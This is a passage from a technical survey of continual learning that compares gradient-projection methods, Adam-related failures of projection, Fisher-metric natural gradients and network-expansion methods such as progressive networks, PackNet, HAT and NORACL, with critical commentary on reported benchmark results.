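TRGP forgot no more than GPM on this benchmark, so its gain must have a different source. Its task-specific matrices let the network reuse old weights, which is a kind of transfer, but they also add trainable parameters. Lin and colleagues did not report a test that deliberately selected unrelated old tasks, which would help separate the two effects. CODE-CL combines looser protection with task-specific matrices. Increasing the number of shared directions above 20 raised its accuracy with little change in forgetting, so the matrices contribute to its accuracy too.

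CUBER shows little sign of the backward transfer (BWT) it was designed to produce. Its BWT was 0.1 on Split CIFAR-100, about zero on 5-Datasets and −0.7 on miniImageNet.

Comparing a method with separate networks is a stricter test of forward transfer. On the twenty CIFAR-100 tasks with related classes, separate full-sized networks for each task averaged 61.0% accuracy. SGP's learning accuracy was about 60.5%, so it learned these tasks no better in sequence than separate networks did from scratch. Its final accuracy was 59.05%, compared with 58.25% for TRGP and 57.72% for GPM.

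## Choosing the distance measure and the optimiser

A projection can fail to protect old tasks even when the method has found the right directions. Whether it fails depends partly on how the method measures angles between weight changes and partly on the optimiser, which turns the gradient into the weight update.

### Right angles depend on the distance measure

Two weight changes $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular in the ordinary sense when $u^{\top}v = 0$. This treats every weight alike, although steps of the same size in two different weights can change a model's predictions by very different amounts. The Fisher information, which EWC uses to rank weights, measures the change in predictions. For a small step $v$,

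$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+v}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}v^{\top}Fv,$$

where the KL divergence on the left is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose $F$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A step of 0.1 in the first weight gives a divergence of 0.02, while the same step in the second gives 0.005.

Two steps $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular in the Fisher metric when $u^{\top}Fv = 0$. The steps $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular in the ordinary sense, but in the Fisher metric $u^{\top}Fv = 3$ and the angle between them is 53 degrees. Ordinary angles also depend on arbitrary choices of scale. If we double the first weight and halve its input, the model computes the same function, but the two steps become $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$ and are no longer perpendicular. Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected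 Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* that lengths in the Fisher metric don't change under such rescaling.

Natural gradient descent uses this metric to choose its steps. It takes the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given change in predictions:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta F^{-1}\nabla L.$$

With the same $F$ and a gradient of $(1, 1)$, plain gradient descent moves both weights equally, while natural gradient descent moves the first weight a quarter as far as the second. Natural gradient descent often needs fewer steps to learn a task, so Khawand and Colliaux (2026) use it for continual learning from a stream of images.

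To first order, a step $v$ leaves the output on an old input $a$ unchanged if $\nabla f(a)^{\top}v = 0$. This condition holds however we scale the weights, because rescaling changes the gradient and the step in opposite ways. The choice of metric therefore doesn't affect whether a step is harmless, only which harmless step a method takes.

### Natural gradients with ordinary projection: ONG

Orthogonal natural gradient descent, from Yadav, Korrapati and Mendoza (2025), in *ONG*, adds natural gradients to orthogonal gradient descent. It multiplies the new task's gradient $g$ by the inverse Fisher matrix and then applies an ordinary projection:

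$$\tilde{g} = F^{-1}g - \sum_i (v_i^{\top}F^{-1}g)\,v_i.$$

The unit vectors $v_i$ span the stored directions of old tasks. ONG multiplies those directions by $F^{-1}$ too, so it stores $F^{-1}\nabla f(a)$ instead of $\nabla f(a)$.

Yadav and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on fifteen tasks each of permuted and rotated MNIST. ONG did worse than orthogonal gradient descent, protecting old tasks less although it learned new ones better. On the rotated digits, its final accuracy on the eighth task was 75.8%, compared with 85.5% for orthogonal gradient descent. On the fifteenth task, which the network had just learned, ONG reached 97.7% and orthogonal gradient descent 94.8%.

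Yadav and colleagues conclude that natural gradients and ordinary projection are in tension, but the algebra suggests a more specific cause. ONG makes the step perpendicular to $F^{-1}\nabla f(a)$, but preserving an old output requires a step perpendicular to $\nabla f(a)$ itself. With the same $F$ as before, an old gradient of $(1, 1)$ and a new gradient of $(1, 0)$, the natural gradient is $(0.25, 0)$, which changes the old output by 0.25 per unit of learning rate. After ONG's projection, the step is about $(0.235, -0.059)$ and still changes the old output by 0.18. Storing the old gradients without multiplying them by $F^{-1}$ would have removed the whole change.

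Step size may also have contributed. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.001, but multiplying by $F^{-1}$ can make steps much longer, and longer steps would produce the same pattern of better learning and more forgetting.

### Projecting in the Fisher metric: FOPNG

Garg and colleagues argue that the projection has to use the Fisher metric too. Their method, FOPNG, stores 80 gradients per old task in the columns of a matrix $G$ and multiplies them by the old tasks' Fisher matrix to get $A = F_{\text{old}}G$. It then takes the step

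$$v = \frac{\eta\,s}{\sqrt{s^{\top}F_{\text{new}}\,s}}, \qquad s = F_{\text{new}}^{-1}Pg, \qquad P = I - A\,(A^{\top}F_{\text{new}}^{-1}A)^{-1}A^{\top}.$$

The method subtracts $v$ from the weights. $P$ is meant to remove the part of the gradient that interferes with old tasks, and $F_{\text{new}}^{-1}$ turns what is left into a natural gradient. The square root gives every step the same length in the Fisher metric, so each step changes the predictions by a similar amount. Both Fisher matrices are diagonal approximations.

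The experiments used five tasks each from permuted MNIST, rotated MNIST, Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10, and ten from Split CIFAR-100, with five runs per method. Split MNIST used one shared head, and the CIFAR tests used a separate head for each task. The paper reports accuracy only as curves.

| Benchmark | Result for FOPNG |
|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Best, with EWC about equal |
| Split MNIST | Best |
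| Split CIFAR-10 | Best |
| Split CIFAR-100 | Ahead of every method except EWC |
| Permuted MNIST | Poor, behind orthogonal gradient descent |

Natural gradient descent without projection did badly on most of these benchmarks, so the projection is necessary. FOPNG took 40–80% longer to train than EWC or orthogonal gradient descent. The comparison did not include GPM, Adam-NSCL or ONG, so it does not directly test whether projecting in the Fisher metric fixes ONG's problem.

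The formula for $P$ is also not an exact projection. With a single weight, no harmless direction exists, so $P$ should be zero, but the formula gives $1 - F_{\text{new}}$. If $F_{\text{new}}$ is 0.1, 90% of the gradient remains. The error arises because the derivation compares the raw gradient with a direction already multiplied by $F_{\text{new}}^{-1}$. Comparing two natural gradients instead would add another $F_{\text{new}}^{-1}$ at the right-hand end of $P$ and make the projection exact.

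Even an exact version could allow some interference, because the diagonal approximation changes which directions are protected. For a linear model with the old input $(0.6, 0.8)$, the diagonal Fisher matrix has diagonal entries proportional to 0.36 and 0.64. A step of length one that is perpendicular to the old gradient in this metric still changes the old output by 0.24.

Garg and colleagues found that FOPNG worked reasonably well even when they estimated the Fisher matrix from a single random example, though results varied more. They present this as a strength, but it may also mean that an accurate metric contributes little to the results and that the stored gradients or the fixed step length matter more.

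### How Adam can undo the protection

Most large networks train with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient (no longer the step $v$ above). It then moves the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Weights with large gradients and weights with small ones therefore take steps of similar size.

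Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, point out that this can cancel a partial projection. Suppose a projection of strength $\alpha$ shrinks one component of the gradient to $1-\alpha$ of its size. Once the running averages have adjusted, $m$ has shrunk by the same factor and $v$ by its square. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the step is

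$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,m}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\,v}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the gradient component in the protected direction halves, but Adam's divisor halves too, so the step keeps its full size. Adam therefore raises the effective learning rate in that direction by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha)$. If the divisor came from the unprojected gradient, the step would be $(1-\alpha)\,m/\sqrt{v}$, as intended.

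Hu and colleagues tested the formula by measuring this factor at eight strengths in a 256-million-parameter language model. They also compared forgetting under ordinary Adam and under a version that calculates the divisor from the unprojected gradient.

| Projection strength $\alpha$ | Predicted factor | Measured factor | Forgetting, ordinary Adam | Forgetting, unprojected divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
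| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 1.47 | 10.6 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.14 | 11.0 | 9.1 |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | 5.38 | 12.2 | 8.6 |

The measured factor was within 8% of the prediction at every strength. This is unsurprising, since it mostly confirms the arithmetic of the divisor. The forgetting scores are more informative. Stronger protection increased forgetting with ordinary Adam but reduced it with the unprojected divisor.

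In a further test, they kept the projected gradient in $m$ and changed only the divisor. Multiplying the squared gradients in the divisor by about 4.3 brought the effective learning rate in old directions close to that of the corrected version, and forgetting fell from 11.0 to 9.4. They conclude that the inflated learning rate explains about 80% of the difference between the two versions. But as they describe it, the multiplication applies to the whole divisor, so it also roughly halves the steps in unprotected directions. A lower learning rate might reduce forgetting by itself, although the measured speed of learning new domains did not change.

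Another control, using gradient descent with momentum, raises a similar doubt. This optimiser has no divisor, so changing how the divisor is calculated should make no difference. Yet forgetting was 11.8 with the ordinary version and 10.9 with the corrected one. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a leftover effect of the momentum. The 0.9-unit difference is about half the 1.9-unit gain they found under Adam, so something other than the divisor may account for part of that gain.

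### Results on a stream of eight text domains

The main experiments trained the same 256-million-parameter model on eight text domains in a fixed order: Wikipedia, news, books, arXiv papers, StackExchange posts, comments from computer code, medical abstracts and financial web pages. Each domain supplied 45 million training tokens. The projection methods protected four directions in each group of parameters, and every method used Adam. Forgetting is the average decline in performance on earlier domains, from the best score to the final one, over three random seeds.

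Hu and colleagues also built a harder stream, in which the new task's gradient overlapped heavily with the protected directions, and a longer stream with sixteen domains. Their fix, Adaptive-OGP, calculates the divisor from the unprojected gradient and weakens the projection when overlap is high.

| Forgetting (lower is better) | Eight domains | High overlap | Sixteen domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 12.6 | 13.2 | – |
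| EWC | 11.5 | – | – |
| SGP | 10.8 | – | – |
| Adam-NSCL | 10.7 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| FOPNG | 10.3 | 12.8 | 14.7 |
| Replay of 0.5% of old data | 9.8 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Corrected divisor, fixed strength | 9.1 | 14.1 | – |
| Adaptive-OGP | 9.1 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

On the ordinary stream, all the projection methods forgot less than EWC, a small amount of replay did better than any of them, and Adaptive-OGP did better than replay. Adaptive-OGP led four rival methods by 1.0–1.3 units after Hu and colleagues tuned each rival separately. The corrected divisor also improved replay, from 9.8 to 8.7.

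On the high-overlap stream, FOPNG and Adam-NSCL lost most of their advantage over training with no protection. The paper describes this as a failure of every ordinary projection method it tested, including orthogonal gradient descent and GPM, but its results for this stream include only FOPNG and Adam-NSCL.

Such high overlap is unusual. The paper measures overlap as the share of the new gradient's squared length that lies inside the protected subspace. The median was 0.52 on the constructed stream, while only 2.6% of measurements on the real text streams were above 0.5. The sixteen-domain results are better evidence of a practical problem because they did not depend on artificially raising the overlap.

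### What the repair does and where it falls short

On the high-overlap stream, forgetting was 13.2 with no protection and 12.6 with ordinary projection at a fixed strength of 0.5. Correcting the divisor at the same strength raised forgetting to 14.1, which is worse than no protection. Because this correction removes the inflation in Adam's learning rate, that inflation can't be the main reason that projection failed there.

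Most of the improvement came from adjusting the strength. Adaptive-OGP sets it to

$$\alpha_t = 0.5\,(1 - \bar{s}_t),$$

where $\bar{s}_t$ is a running average of the overlap. At the high-overlap stream's median of 0.52, the strength falls to 0.24. This adjustment alone cut forgetting from 12.6 to 10.8 with Adam's ordinary divisor, and the corrected divisor then cut it to 9.4.

Weaker protection reduces forgetting, probably because training on a closely related domain also refreshes the old one, and strict projection blocks this benefit. In another experiment, the researchers raised the overlap by mixing old text into the new domain. Forgetting without protection fell from 12.6 to 6.9 when 80% of the text came from the old domain, while fixed projection under ordinary Adam raised it to 13.1. Some of the drop without protection is expected, because mixing in old text is a form of replay. For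 the same reason, this experiment measures a different kind of overlap from the high-overlap stream, where forgetting without protection was slightly worse than usual.

The results are also inconsistent in one place. Forgetting without protection was 12.6 both in the main comparison and when no old text was mixed in, but forgetting with ordinary projection was 11.0 in the main comparison and 8.8 with no old text. This reduces the benefit of correcting the divisor from 1.9 units in the main comparison to 0.6, so the size of the benefit is uncertain even on the ordinary stream.

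Hu and colleagues also tested the correction on TRACE with Llama-2-7B-chat, training LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank matrices added to the frozen model. With the correction, accuracy was 55.2% and forgetting was 10.8, compared with 53.9% and 12.7 for the best ordinary projection method. Replaying 5% of old data gave about the same accuracy, 54.8%, and less forgetting, 9.4. The correction requires knowing roughly when one task ends and the next begins, and Hu and colleagues did not test it on larger models.

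### Projecting the gradient or the finished step

Adam-NSCL projects the step after Adam has computed it, because Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, which can also undo a strict projection made beforehand. Suppose the old input is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the new task's gradient is always $(1.4, 0.2)$. Projection removes the part along the old input and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. The table compares the resulting steps in multiples of the learning rate, omitting the minus sign for descent.

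| Procedure | Step | Size of change in old output |
|---|---|---|
| Adam without projection | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Project the gradient, then apply Adam | (1, −1) | 0.2 |
| The same, but with an unprojected divisor | (0.57, −3) | 2.1 |
| Apply Adam, then project the finished step | (0.16, −0.12) | 0 |

In this example, correcting the divisor does more harm than using no projection. The second weight's gradient is small before projection because two larger parts nearly cancel. Projection removes one of them, and Adam divides what is left by the small original value. Only projecting the finished step guarantees protection. The example shows that correcting the divisor does not, although the effect is much milder (0.33 here) in Adaptive-OGP, which never uses more than half strength.

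This determines which published methods the criticism reaches:

- **Adam-NSCL** avoids the conflict, because Adam's averages come from the unprojected gradient. Hu and colleagues adapted its official code and list it among the methods that feed a projected gradient into Adam. If that label is accurate, they tested a different algorithm from the published one.
- **FOPNG** computes its own steps after the first task and does not pass them through Adam. The comparison used a reimplementation that did.
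- **GPM and orthogonal gradient descent** project the gradient. Their guarantees hold for plain gradient descent, but not if someone runs the same projection through Adam.
- **SGP** only shrinks some gradient components, so it would be especially vulnerable if it fed the scaled gradient into Adam.
- **EWC** leaves the new task's gradient as it is and adds a penalty. The "EWC-style" test in the paper instead shrinks that gradient on important weights, so its results don't carry over directly to EWC.

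The criticism therefore applies to a common way of combining projection with Adam, and much less to the methods as published. The poor scores for Adam-NSCL and FOPNG on the high-overlap stream are weak evidence against the published versions.

*FOGO* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) also projects the finished step. It builds on Muon, an optimiser that sets every singular value of a layer's averaged gradient to 1 so that a few strong directions don't dominate the update. For task sequences without replay, FOGO stores the main directions of past updates in a matrix $Q$ and subtracts any part of the finished step that lies along them. This makes the step exactly perpendicular to the stored directions, though weight decay, if used, can still move the weights along them.

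This version of FOGO reached 72.05% accuracy on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, while GPM reached 70.67% with about the same amount of memory. The results come from four seeds, and FOGO's standard deviation was 1.33 points, so the lead is uncertain.

Changing the optimiser can reduce forgetting even without protecting old directions. Nguyen and colleagues started with a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained it on the four styles of image in PACS, one after another. PACS shows the same seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Average forgetting was 15.5 points with Adam and 9.4 with Muon. A version of FOGO with a smaller memory of past directions reduced it to 6.8. Switching from Adam to Muon accounted for more of the improvement than FOGO's additions did, although the scores varied by two to four points between runs.

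## Adding or reserving capacity for new tasks

A projection method has to fit each new task into the directions that old tasks leave free, and these can run out. Another way to avoid interference is to give each task weights that later tasks cannot change. A method can add these weights when a task arrives or reserve them within a network of fixed size. A simpler option is to start with a much wider network, which may reduce interference between tasks.

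### Progressive networks

Progressive networks, which Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2016, train an ordinary network on the first task and then freeze it. For each later task they add another network, called a column, which also receives features from all the earlier columns. The activity in layer $l$ of column $k$ is

$$h^{(k)}_l = \sigma\Big(W^{(k)}_l h^{(k)}_{l-1} + \sum_{j<k} U^{(k,j)}_l h^{(j)}_{l-1}\Big),$$

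where $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity, $W$ holds the weights within the column, and each $U$ holds the lateral connections from an earlier column. Only the new column's $W$ and $U$ train.

Connections run only from old columns to new ones. An old column's output therefore depends only on the input and on frozen weights, so changing the new weights cannot affect it. Unlike the guarantees for projection methods, this one holds for every possible input and does not depend on a sample of old data.

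This design requires knowing the task at test time to pick the right column. It also rules out positive backward transfer. Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026) point out in *NORACL* that new tasks can use old features in such designs, but later learning cannot improve the features for old tasks.

The lateral connections make the network grow quadratically. Take a hidden layer with 100 inputs and 100 units in every column. Each column needs 10,000 weights of its own and another 10,000 for each earlier column, so the $k$-th task adds $10{,}000\,k$ weights. The total after $T$ tasks is

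$$10{,}000 \times \frac{T(T+1)}{2},$$

or 550,000 weights for ten tasks and 2.1 million for twenty. Without lateral connections, the totals would be 100,000 and 200,000. Bakshi, Pattanaik and Srinivasan (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, describe the growth of progressive networks as linear, which is true of the columns but leaves out the connections between them. Narrower columns reduce the total, but it still grows quadratically.

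Even linear growth is a drawback. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that using a separate model for every task only shifts the difficulty to storage, capacity or computation, which must keep growing.

### Growing by less than a whole column

Dynamically expandable networks (DEN), from Yoon and colleagues in 2017, add individual neurons. DEN first uses a sparsity penalty to find the existing units that a new task needs, and retrains only those. If the loss stays too high, it adds neurons. It can also duplicate important units so that old and new tasks use different copies. DEN reduces forgetting but cannot rule it out, because it keeps training some old weights. At test time, it needs the task label so that it can leave out neurons added after that task.

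Additive parameter decomposition (APD), a later method from the same group, starts from the idea that a task's weights are a shared part plus a correction:

$$W_t = W_{\text{shared}} + \tau_t.$$

A penalty keeps most entries of the task-specific correction $\tau_t$ at zero, so a task that resembles earlier ones adds few nonzero values. The shared parameters keep training, with a penalty on changes that would disturb old tasks. Applying the right correction requires the task label.

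### Reserving part of a fixed network

PackNet, by Mallya and Lazebnik, trains all the free weights on a task. It then prunes the least important ones, retrains the rest to recover accuracy, and freezes them. On the next task, the network can use the frozen weights, but training changes only the pruned ones. At test time, a mask for the task switches off all weights trained for later tasks.

When each task reserves some of the weights in a fixed-size network, the free weights can run out quickly. If each task takes half of the free weights in a network with a million weights, the first task gets 500,000, the second 250,000 and the tenth about 1,000. Taking a smaller share leaves more weights for later tasks but gives the early ones fewer.

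HAT, by Serrà and colleagues, reserves neurons instead of individual weights. For each task it learns a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every unit. Let $a_i$ and $a_j$ be the largest mask values that any old task gave to the units at the two ends of a weight. During a new task, HAT multiplies that weight's gradient by

$$1 - \min(a_i, a_j).$$

If both values are 1, the weight cannot change. If either is 0, the weight trains freely, which is safe because the network multiplies that unit's activity by zero on old tasks. Values in between slow the weight's changes without stopping them, which may be why HAT still forgot a little in the 2021 miniImageNet experiment.

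| Approach | What is frozen | What trains on a new task | Task label needed at test time? | How size grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive networks | All earlier columns | The new column and its lateral connections | Yes | Quadratically |
| DEN | Weights the new task does not select | Selected old units and any new ones | Yes | By the neurons added |
| APD | Nothing completely | The shared part and a new correction | Yes | By the nonzero entries of each correction |
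| PackNet | Weights that earlier tasks kept | The remaining weights | Yes | Fixed, apart from the masks |
| HAT | Weights between reserved units | Other weights and a new mask | Yes | Fixed, apart from the masks |
| Wider network from the start | Nothing | Everything | Depends on the test setting | Fixed, but larger |

### The twenty-task comparison

Saha and colleagues compared GPM with networks that grow, using CIFAR-100 divided into twenty tasks of five related classes. They used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and averaged results over five task orders. They ran only GPM and copied all the other results from the APD paper.

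| Method | Accuracy | Final size (original network = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive networks | 50.76% | 271% |
| DEN | 51.10% | 191% |
| RCL (an agent learns how many neurons to add) | 51.99% | 184% |
| APD | 56.81% | 130% |
| GPM | 57.72% | 100% |
| A separate full-sized network per task | 61.00% | 2,000% |

GPM scored 0.9 points higher than APD without adding any weights, but the gap is small and different groups ran the experiments, so the two methods may be equally accurate. The size column counts the network but not the directions that GPM stores. Saha and colleagues write that GPM used 84% fewer parameters than RCL and 30% fewer than APD, but by their own figures the savings are 46% and 23%.

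Progressive networks cannot forget, yet they scored ten points below separate networks, probably because their columns were small. The twenty columns together were 271% of the size of the original network, so each averaged less than 14% of it, even with lateral connections. The comparison therefore shows that progressive networks do poorly when their total size is limited, but not how they would do with full-sized columns. It also lacks a useful baseline, twenty separate small networks with the same total size as APD or GPM.

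### Deciding when to grow

Adding weights is wasteful if the existing ones can handle a new task. Adaptive plasticity improvement (API), which Liang and Li introduced in 2023, measures how much of the new task's gradient remains after gradient projection and expands the network when too little is left.

NORACL combines growth with EWC. It works in the domain-incremental setting, so it needs no task label at test time. During training, it adds neurons to a layer only when two measurements exceed their thresholds.

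One is the share of the layer's neurons that produce independent activity. NORACL takes the singular values of the layer's activations on a batch of examples, counts those above a small threshold, and divides by the number of neurons $M$ to get $\varphi$. The layer qualifies for growth if

$$\varphi > \gamma\,\varphi_0,$$

where $\varphi_0$ is the value at the end of the previous task and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The number of new neurons is about $M(\varphi - \gamma\varphi_0)$. In a layer of 40 neurons with $\varphi_0 = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, a current value of 0.85 would add five.

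The other measurement is meant to detect when a layer's existing weights are too important to overwrite. It compares a chosen percentile of the layer's Fisher information with a running average from past tasks. But NORACL calculates the current Fisher information on the new task's data, so a high value shows that the new task is sensitive to the layer's weights. This is only indirect evidence that old tasks need them.

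New neurons start with no EWC penalty. Their outgoing weights start at zero, so adding them does not change the network's output. This guarantee is weaker than that of progressive networks, because the new neurons may also respond to old inputs and can change old answers once their outgoing weights grow.

Raghunathan and colleagues compared NORACL with fixed networks that also used EWC, over five seeds. These are the results with two hidden layers.

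| Network | Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | Rotated MNIST, 5 tasks | Split MNIST, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 12,900 parameters | 41.9% | 56.1% | 72.1% |
| Fixed, 26,400 parameters | 56.5% | 63.3% | 71.2% |
| Fixed, 54,900 parameters | 73.3% | 75.2% | 72.5% |
| NORACL | 79.4% (49,200 parameters) | 74.9% (42,900) | 73.9% (23,300) |

With the same settings, NORACL grew more than twice as large on permuted digits as on split digits. Permuting the pixels makes old low-level features useless for new tasks, and most of the growth on permuted digits was in the first layer. On split digits, where low-level features carry over, the second layer grew more. NORACL's lead over the best fixed network on permuted digits is well beyond the variation between seeds, but the differences on the other two benchmarks are within that variation.

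In a longer test on fifty permuted MNIST tasks, NORACL started with 32 neurons in each of two layers and finished with higher accuracy than a fixed network that had NORACL's final size from the start. Growing later probably helped because the fixed network spread its early tasks over all its neurons, and EWC then limited how much those neurons could change. NORACL's final accuracy was still only about 48%, and Raghunathan and colleagues expect that a much larger fixed network would have done better than either.

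Starting with a large network can also work better than growing one. *LACE* (Tathe, 2026) adds a dimension to a layer whenever the training loss jumps. On fifty synthetic text domains, a network that grew from 8 to 38 dimensions reached 67.6% accuracy, while one that started with 48 reached 88.4%. Tathe saw no significant forgetting in the tracked models, so these experiments mainly concern the capacity to learn. With no penalty using up spare neurons, having them early was an advantage.

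### Structural knowledge fusion

Bakshi and colleagues designed their method for the class-incremental setting. For each new task, it trains a small separate network of about 2.8 million parameters, called a specialist. It then combines the specialist's features with those of earlier specialists through shared layers, while replaying 20 stored images per class. It keeps earlier specialists frozen but continues to train the shared layers and the classifier.

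The combined model also gets 64 new channels if a novelty score is above 0.2. After the new feature vector is scaled to length one, the score is the length of the part that lies outside the subspace of old features.

This happened for every real task, so the benchmarks never tested the decision to hold back. The old features on CIFAR-100 occupied 32 directions in a 64-channel space, where a random vector would have a novelty score of about $\sqrt{32/64} = 0.71$. The first new task scored 0.702 and later ones scored between 0.65 and 0.73, close to the random value, so the scores are weak evidence of how novel the images were.

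On synthetic tasks with known overlap, the score followed the overlap, and the gate made the expected choice in all three planned checks. However, a model that never expanded reached 98.3% accuracy, compared with 98.1–98.2% for the gated versions and 97.4% for one that always expanded. The gate also has little effect on model size, because the method keeps a specialist for every task anyway. In a five-task experiment, the extra channels accounted for about 1% of the parameters.

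On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, the method reached an average accuracy of 22.3%, compared with 16.2% for ordinary replay and 9.1% for Learning without Forgetting. These figures come from one run per method. The combined model ended with 28.1 million parameters, while the others had 11.2 million.

The five-task experiment, which Bakshi and colleagues repeated with several seeds, shows what contributed to the results.

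| Version | Average accuracy | Accuracy on worst task |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 41.0% | 33.6% |
| Without extra channels | 40.5% | 24.8% |
| Without replay and the related penalties | 16.4% | 0.0% |

The extra channels made accuracy more even across tasks but barely raised the average. Replay and the penalties that depend on it had a much larger effect. All three versions kept their frozen specialists, so freezing features did not prevent forgetting while the layers that combine them kept changing. Even the complete method lost an average of 57.9 points on earlier tasks in the ten-task run.

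### Added layers on a blood-flow problem

Most of this evidence comes from image classification, but *SLE-FNO* (Elhadidy, D'Souza and Arzani, 2026) tested continual learning on a physics problem. It used a Fourier neural operator, a network that maps one field to another partly by transforming frequency components. The network predicts the average shear stress on the wall of a simulated aneurysm from the concentration of a substance in the blood.

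The researchers trained the network on 160 simulations and tested it on another 40 (task A). They then adapted it to three new combinations of vessel shape and blood flow, each with only eight training and two test simulations. Their method, SLE-FNO, freezes the network after task A and adds one layer for each later task. Each new layer outputs a correction to the frozen network's features. The three added layers increased the parameter count by 1.5%, 1.5% and 4.4%.

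The table gives scores after the last task, averaged over five data splits with two seeds each. The task was known at test time.

| Method | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.572 | 0.265 | 0.192 | 0.864 | 0.473 |
| Orthogonal gradient descent | 0.654 | 0.390 | 0.308 | 0.859 | 0.553 |
| EWC | 0.756 | 0.794 | 0.750 | 0.785 | 0.771 |
| Replay (examples chosen by clustering) | 0.841 | 0.854 | 0.740 | 0.860 | 0.824 |
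| PiggyBack | 0.985 | 0.891 | 0.781 | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| LoRA, one adapter per task | 0.985 | 0.894 | 0.784 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| SLE-FNO | 0.985 | 0.898 | 0.789 | 0.830 | 0.876 |

These scores make the methods look more accurate than they are. Elhadidy and colleagues convert the relative error $r$ into a score of $e^{-0.6r}$, so a score of 0.79 means an error of about 39%. A model that predicted zero everywhere would score 0.55, which is about the average score for orthogonal gradient descent.

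The three methods with a frozen base network forgot nothing and outperformed replay overall, though replay stored only 18 examples. Their advantage was largest on task A, which had by far the most data, but replay scored higher than all three on task D. The differences among the three were much smaller than the variation between runs.

PiggyBack learns a mask over the frozen weights. Elhadidy and colleagues let the mask take any continuous value for each weight, so storing one takes as much space as another copy of the network, far more than the other two methods need. Such a mask can also turn any nonzero weight into any other value.

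EWC did much better than orthogonal gradient descent, but the paper's formula for orthogonal gradient descent stores only one gradient per old task, while the original method stored 200. The comparison is therefore a weak test of projection, and it also left out GPM.

Elhadidy and colleagues also tried working without task labels. They fitted a model of each task's inputs and sent each test example to the layer whose model reconstructed it best. Accuracy stayed the same except on task D at the final stage, where it fell. Task labels are therefore not always necessary for separate modules, but choosing a module without them is another possible source of error.

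### Does a wider network forget less?

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021) that widening a network reduces forgetting, even without a special training method. Guha and Lakshman found in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (2024) that each further increase in width reduces it less.

Widening a network doesn't always help. In the NORACL experiments, quadrupling the size of a fixed network with EWC raised accuracy on permuted digits by more than 30 points but made almost no difference on split digits. On CIFAR-10 with frozen pretrained features, networks with 82,000 to 1.5 million parameters all scored about 85%. More neurons seem to help when tasks need different features and the network is too small to hold them all.

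Graldi and colleagues found that extra width reduced forgetting only when it made training lazier. If that holds generally, wider networks forget less because they learn fewer new features, which can also limit how well they learn.

### When extra neurons make forgetting worse

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) reports a case where adding neurons increased forgetting. The study used small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull or a butterfly. They came from Picbreeder, a system where people bred images by repeatedly choosing which ones to develop further. Many of these networks represent a regularity once and reuse it, so changing a single weight can open the skull's mouth without altering the rest of the face.

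The researchers trained each network on only part of its picture. They gradually changed the target for that part to a variation, such as an open mouth, then back to the original, and repeated the cycle. They measured forgetting as the damage to the rest of the picture. The Picbreeder networks forgot less than networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same images. This advantage disappeared when the new target was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, which did not fit the network's structure.

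The next experiment added trainable neurons to every layer of the Picbreeder networks. Their outgoing connections started close to zero, so the picture looked the same at first. In every task, forgetting after ten cycles increased steadily with the number of added neurons. Lehman and Stanley attribute this to gradient descent using the spare neurons to build new features that fit the trained region but don't reflect the picture's overall structure.

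The added neurons also gave each training step more weights to change, which could have made the steps larger and more disruptive. Either way, the result shows that unprotected spare capacity can be harmful. NORACL starts its new neurons in much the same way but protects the old weights with EWC.

The finding is consistent with the studies of width. Among the ordinary networks in the same experiments, relatively large and deep ones forgot less, partly because of their activation functions and optimiser, but those networks had their full size from the start. The added neurons disrupted compact networks that were already well organised, a kind that gradient descent doesn't usually produce.

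### How isolation relates to projection

Freezing weights and projecting updates look like different strategies. Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Guarantees for Parameter Isolation in Continual Learning*, show that both can enforce the same condition. If the network has reached a minimum on each old task and later training stays close to it, an update $\Delta$ causes no forgetting when

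$$\Delta^{\top}\Big(\sum_o H_o\Big)\Delta = 0,$$

where $H_o$ is the Hessian of old task $o$. The update must avoid every direction in which an old task's loss is curved.

PackNet and progressive networks meet this condition by not updating any weight that belongs to an old task. Orthogonal gradient descent meets the condition if it stores the gradients of all old outputs. The proof for GPM assumes that the Hessian has no interactions between layers. The layer-by-layer argument works without this assumption, as long as GPM protects all old inputs to every layer.

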